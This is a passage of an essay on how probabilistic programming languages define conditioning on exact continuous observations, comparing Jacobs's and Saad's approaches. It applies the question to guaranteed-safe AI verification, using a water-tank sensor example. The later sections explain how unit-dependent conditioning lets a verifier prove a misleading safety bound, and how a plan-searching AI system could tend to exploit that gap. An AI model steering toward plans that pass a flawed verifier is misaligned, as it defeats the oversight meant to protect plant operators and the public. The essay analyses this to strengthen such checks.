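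The proof takes only a few lines. The event in the program, E(2, 90), is that either the coin shows heads and the height measurement is 2 metres, or it shows tails and the mass measurement is 90 kilograms. With other data it might have been E(1, 90). A run with tails and 90 kilograms belongs to both events, but a run with heads and 2 metres belongs only to the first, so the events overlap without being identical. Two different values of a single quantity can't correspond to overlapping events, because each run gives the quantity only one value.

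Without such a quantity, one cannot check whether the program's answers for different data are consistent. Normally, averaging the conditional distributions over all possible readings, weighted by how often each occurs, must give back the original distribution. One cannot make this check when the events overlap.

Saad then shows that the interval widths fill this gap in Jacobs's language. The probability of heads is 0.384 with widths of 1 centimetre and 1 kilogram, as before, but 0.984 with widths of 1 metre and 1 kilogram. Saad regards the widths as arbitrary constants from outside the statistical model.

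Jacobs would not dispute the calculation. Jacobs intends the result to depend on the widths, and says in the abstract that the programmer has to be explicit about the limit. A reader of the program can see the widths and argue about them, whereas in existing languages the choice of units determines the result implicitly. Saad is right that the widths are arbitrary if the programmer made them up so that the program would run, but not if they record the precision of a real tape measure and a real set of scales.

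Proposition 3.2 also proves less than it seems to, because its proof does not use continuity. Suppose the height is the roll of a six-sided die and the mass is the roll of a twenty-sided one. The events "heads and 2, or tails and 5" and "heads and 1, or tails and 5" overlap in the same way, so there is no observation map here either. But the first event has positive probability, so the elementary formula for conditional probability gives heads a probability of 10/13. A program can therefore be meaningful without an observation map. The lack of one matters for continuous data because conditioning on an event of probability zero requires additional structure, and an observation map is the usual way to supply it.

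### Disintegration

Saad's own proposal requires the observation map. It is based on disintegration, which splits a distribution into a family of conditional distributions, one for each value z of the observed quantity Z. Under the distribution for z, Z must equal z with certainty. Drawing Z and then drawing a run from the distribution for that value must reproduce the original program's distribution. For Z = X², the solution is to flip a fair coin and set X to √z or −√z.

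These requirements do not determine the distribution at any single value of zero probability, so one could change it at z = 4 alone and both would still hold. Saad accepts this because data from the model will almost never equal a value chosen in advance, and guarantees correct answers for almost all data rather than for one particular number. A user with a single data set may find that less comforting, though in practice Saad's formula still gives that user a definite answer.

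In Saad's language, observe statements no longer appear in the middle of a program. Each program ends by returning the observed quantities, and one final statement gives their values. The conditional density of a run that agrees with the data is then proportional to

density of the run × r / J.

The factor J measures how strongly the observation map stretches distances near that run. The factor r is 1 or 0, depending on the rank of the path that the run takes through the program's branches. The rank is the number of independent continuous quantities that the observation fixes on that path. A path of rank m comes within ε of the data with a probability of order ε^m. Only the paths of lowest rank that could have produced the data keep r = 1. Jacobs makes the same selection by keeping the lowest power of ε.

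The type 3 program, with sound levels x and y, shows the effect of J. If the program returns y − x and the user observes 0, J is constant and the expected energy is about 139 million. If it returns exp(y) − exp(x) and the user observes 0, J is proportional to exp(x) and the expected energy is 518. Jacobs gets the same two numbers by changing the width. In programs without branches, then, the two approaches differ mainly in where the programmer writes down the choice.

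Saad does not work through the type 2 program, which measures the height only after heads, but the rules determine its result, which depends on what the program returns after tails. One version returns the measurement after heads and an empty list after tails. The value 2.0 then shows that the coin landed heads, and the average height is 1.988 metres. Another version returns the constant 2.0 after tails. Tails then has rank 0 and heads has rank 1, so tails is certain and the average is 1.7 metres. Jacobs's reading, in which runs with tails pass automatically, matches the second version.

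For the type 1 program, the tape measure and the scales could share one display that shows a number without a unit. If it shows 90, with heights in centimetres and masses in kilograms, the densities are 0.0023 for heads and 0.0106 for tails, and the probability of heads is 0.18. Nobody has to choose a width, because both densities are per unit of the same display. But this experiment differs from Jacobs's, in which the data are 2 metres or 90 kilograms.

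A programmer can still write Jacobs's version in Saad's language by returning the height measurement minus 2 after heads and the mass measurement minus 90 after tails, and observing 0. The answer is 0.984, or 0.384 if the heights are in centimetres, so it again depends on the units. Saad discusses this map and rejects it because it has the data built into it and would have to change with every new measurement. But the proposed syntax still allows it, so programmers have to avoid it themselves, just as they have to take care with Jacobs's widths.

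Saad accepts neighbourhood limits that come from a single observation map. A theorem that Johann Pfanzagl published in 1979 justifies these limits. As the neighbourhoods of the observed value z shrink, the distributions conditioned on them converge weakly to the conditional distribution, for almost every z. Different families of neighbourhoods give the same answer except on a set of values with probability zero. Saad objects to widths that vary from branch to branch and need not correspond to one neighbourhood of one observed quantity.

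### What disintegration demands of a language

Software for disintegration existed before either paper. Hakaru, an earlier probabilistic language, rewrites a program so that the observed quantity comes first and everything else depends on it. The user can then insert the data. Chung-chieh Shan and Norman Ramsey described this method, which relies on symbolic rules, in 2017. Stein and Staton note that it can answer only certain queries, and Saad adds that existing systems of this kind do not cover several of the constructs in the new theory.

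As far as Saad knows, no existing language supports that theory in full. Saad did not build one, and lists several obstacles. The software needs the ranks of all paths that could have produced the data, and these ranks are a property of the whole program, not of the run in progress. Each path must also have a constant rank. The map X² has rank 0 at X = 0 and rank 1 elsewhere, so if X can be exactly 0 with positive probability, the programmer or the compiler must split the program into separate cases.

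Finding runs that agree exactly with the data may be the hardest part. When the observed quantities are themselves random draws, the software can set them to the observed values and draw the rest, as importance sampling does. For a general observation map, the runs that fit the data may form a complicated curve or surface, and there is no standard way to sample from it. Saad expects practical languages to need help from the user or from specialised equation solvers. Jacobs's method requires a width at each observation but otherwise uses ordinary importance sampling.

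## Why conditioning matters for formally specified world models

Some AI safety researchers want to prove that an AI system's plans are acceptably safe before anyone carries them out. Such a proof needs a mathematical model of the world, and a probabilistic program is one way to write that model. The proof would then depend on how the programming language defines conditioning. Jacobs does not discuss AI safety, so any consequence of the paradoxes for such proofs is an inference from his paper.

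### Checking plans against a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of methods with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, or some other quantitative guarantee, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For a self-driving car, the world model might describe other vehicles, pedestrians and the weather, and the specification might limit the probability of a collision.

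"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that testing alone cannot give this kind of assurance, because testers can miss serious failures. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users still found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. A world model also makes it possible to write requirements about outcomes, such as injuries, as well as about the text or commands the system produces.

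Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. A level 9 verifier gives "a sound bound on the probability of failure", meaning the true probability is no higher than the reported value. Level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for people to read and check. But such a proof holds only relative to the world model.

The paper describes probabilistic programs as a promising way to write world models. Engineers can write them by hand for well-understood settings, such as aircraft controllers. In more complicated settings, language models could write them and human experts could audit them. The world models could also learn from data, by starting with a distribution over possible theories and conditioning it on what people or sensors observe. Exact calculation is usually too slow, so the paper suggests approximations such as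 sequential Monte Carlo, which can revise a probabilistic program as new data arrive. Stuart Russell, a co-author, knows the pitfalls of conditioning well, having co-written the 2018 paper by Wu and colleagues on programs that mix probabilities with densities.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on these ideas through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme. David Dalrymple launched the programme and is now its technical advisor, and Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, is its director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that powerful AI could work in critical settings with a "gatekeeper" verifying the AI's actions.

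Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, that the plan changed because AI advanced faster than the programme had expected and international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to modelling and verification tools. Cybersecurity became the first area of application, and ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects there.

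The tools are still meant for a much wider range of systems. Ammann wants modelling languages that combine discrete with continuous quantities and deterministic with random behaviour. They should represent both Bayesian uncertainty, which comes with probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can assign probabilities with confidence. A specification might cap the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. Once a system is running, monitors would check whether new observations fit the model. Possible applications include water operations, industrial process control and updating models from several kinds of evidence.

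The thesis does not specify how these languages should define conditioning. That would fall to the programme's theory teams, which ARIA asked to write the languages' formal semantics, the exact mathematical meaning of each program. Sam Staton, who developed exact conditioning with Stein, leads an active project on probability theory for safe AI. Ohad Kammar, who co-wrote the 2017 definition by Heunen and colleagues that has the paradoxes, led a project that has now closed. ARIA's project list does not show whether either project covers conditioning.

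### A valid proof about the wrong number

A verifier proves something about the number that the language's semantics assigns to "the probability of harm". Under soft conditioning, this number can depend on the choice of units. The proof may then be correct, and the number may really be below the limit, even though the number isn't the probability anyone had in mind.

Suppose a sensor measures how far the water in a tank is above or below its normal level. The sensor is faulty with probability 0.01, and when faulty it reads exactly 0. Otherwise its readings follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 metre. The sensor reads 0, and the operators must shut the plant down if the probability of a fault is above 0.5.

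A faulty sensor reads 0 with probability 1. For a working sensor, the usual method takes the density at 0, which is 0.399 per metre. The probability of a fault comes out as

0.01 × 1 / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.399) = 0.025.

The density changes with the unit, while the 0.01 for a faulty sensor stays the same:

| Unit | Density at 0 | Calculated probability of a fault | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metre | 0.399 | 0.025 | Keep running |
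| Inch | 0.0101 | 0.499 | Keep running |
| Centimetre | 0.00399 | 0.72 | Shut down |
| Millimetre | 0.000399 | 0.96 | Shut down |

Taken literally, the model implies that a sensor reading exactly 0 is certainly faulty. A faulty sensor always reads 0, and a working one does so with probability zero. The reading therefore has a total probability of 0.01, all from faults, and the elementary formula for conditional probability gives a fault probability of 1. Jacobs's infinitesimal probabilities give the same result.

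Saad agrees with Jacobs about this kind of program, which poses the same problem as Wu and colleagues' example of a student with a grade average of exactly 4.0. Saad considers the problem a sound statistical question, provided that both branches observe the same quantity. Moving the observe statement out of the branch doesn't fix the error. Saad rewrites a similar program to pick a distribution first and then make a single observation, but the new version means the same thing as the original, and its weights still mix a probability with a density.

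A real sensor has a limited resolution. If the display rounds to the nearest millimetre, a working sensor shows 0 with probability 0.000399. Given a reading of 0, the probability of a fault is then 0.96 in any unit. Out of 100,000 such sensors, about 1,000 are faulty and all show 0. About 40 of the 99,000 working sensors also show 0, so roughly 96% of the zeros come from faulty sensors. The program in millimetres gets the same figure from densities only because its unit happens to match the display's resolution.

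Suppose the specification allows the plant to keep running after a reading of 0 only if the probability of a fault is at most 5%. Using the program in metres, a verifier can correctly prove that the calculated probability, 2.5%, is below this limit, and the plant keeps running with a sensor that is almost certainly broken. An expert auditing the model will find that both the fault rate and the spread of water levels are right. A run-time monitor that compares readings with the model won't raise an alarm either, because zeros turn up as often as the model predicts. To find the error, someone would have to inspect the sensors that showed 0 and compare the share that are broken with the calculated 2.5%.

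The error could also be systematic. If a language model writes the world model, it also picks the units. A system that searches for plans that pass the verifier will tend to find plans whose risk the calculation understates, even if nobody intends this. Dalrymple and colleagues raise a similar concern about safety specifications, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

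Jacobs and Saad disagree when the branches use different sensors, for instance when one branch observes an exact water level in metres and the other an exact pressure in kilopascals. Saad would reject such a program because it has no single observation map. Jacobs would accept it, but if both readings are possible, someone could choose a pair of interval widths to satisfy almost any safety limit, so an auditor would have to check the widths against the real instruments. A control system that records which sensor sent each reading avoids this dispute, because the record shows which branch occurred and nobody has to compare metres with kilopascals.

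### How much this matters in practice

The branching paradoxes do not affect the many models that make the same observations in every run, as long as each observation is always discrete or always continuous. A language can also enforce such restrictions with a type system, a set of rules that a compiler checks automatically. Saad mentions one that Alexander Lew and colleagues published in 2020, which rejects programs where a quantity is discrete in one branch and continuous in another, as in the sensor example.

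Modelling the instrument's real precision also removes the problem, and can be more accurate than assuming an exact reading. For a display that rounds to the nearest centimetre, the probability of a fault is 0.72, whereas infinitesimal probabilities give 1. If nobody knows the resolution, a verifier could treat it as Knightian uncertainty and check a range of values. Any resolution between a millimetre and a centimetre gives a probability between 0.72 and 0.96, so the operators should shut the plant down in every case.

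Some guarantees do not involve conditioning. Before the sensor gives any reading, the probability that the plant will run with a faulty sensor is at most 1%, whatever the units. But this bound is an average over all possible readings, so it may not hold once an operator has seen a reading of 0. The definition of conditioning matters when a guarantee concerns the current situation, or when the system acts on updated probabilities. It matters less for much of ARIA's current work on cybersecurity, where a typical task, proving that software meets its specification, involves no continuous measurements.

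A wrong model may well be the larger source of error. If only one sensor in 10,000 is faulty rather than one in 100, the probability of a fault after a reading of 0 on the millimetre display drops from 0.96 to 0.20, and the decision changes. Dalrymple and colleagues address wrong models in general by including uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. In their simplest example, the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each of n steps, so a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)^n. For δ = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this bound is only 37%. They add that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

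An allowance for model error does not cover a faulty definition of conditioning, however. In the sensor example, the calculated probability can be wrong even when the model is perfectly accurate, so better data about tanks and sensors would not help. The repair is much easier than building an accurate model of the world, because the sensor program needs only one more number, the resolution of the display.
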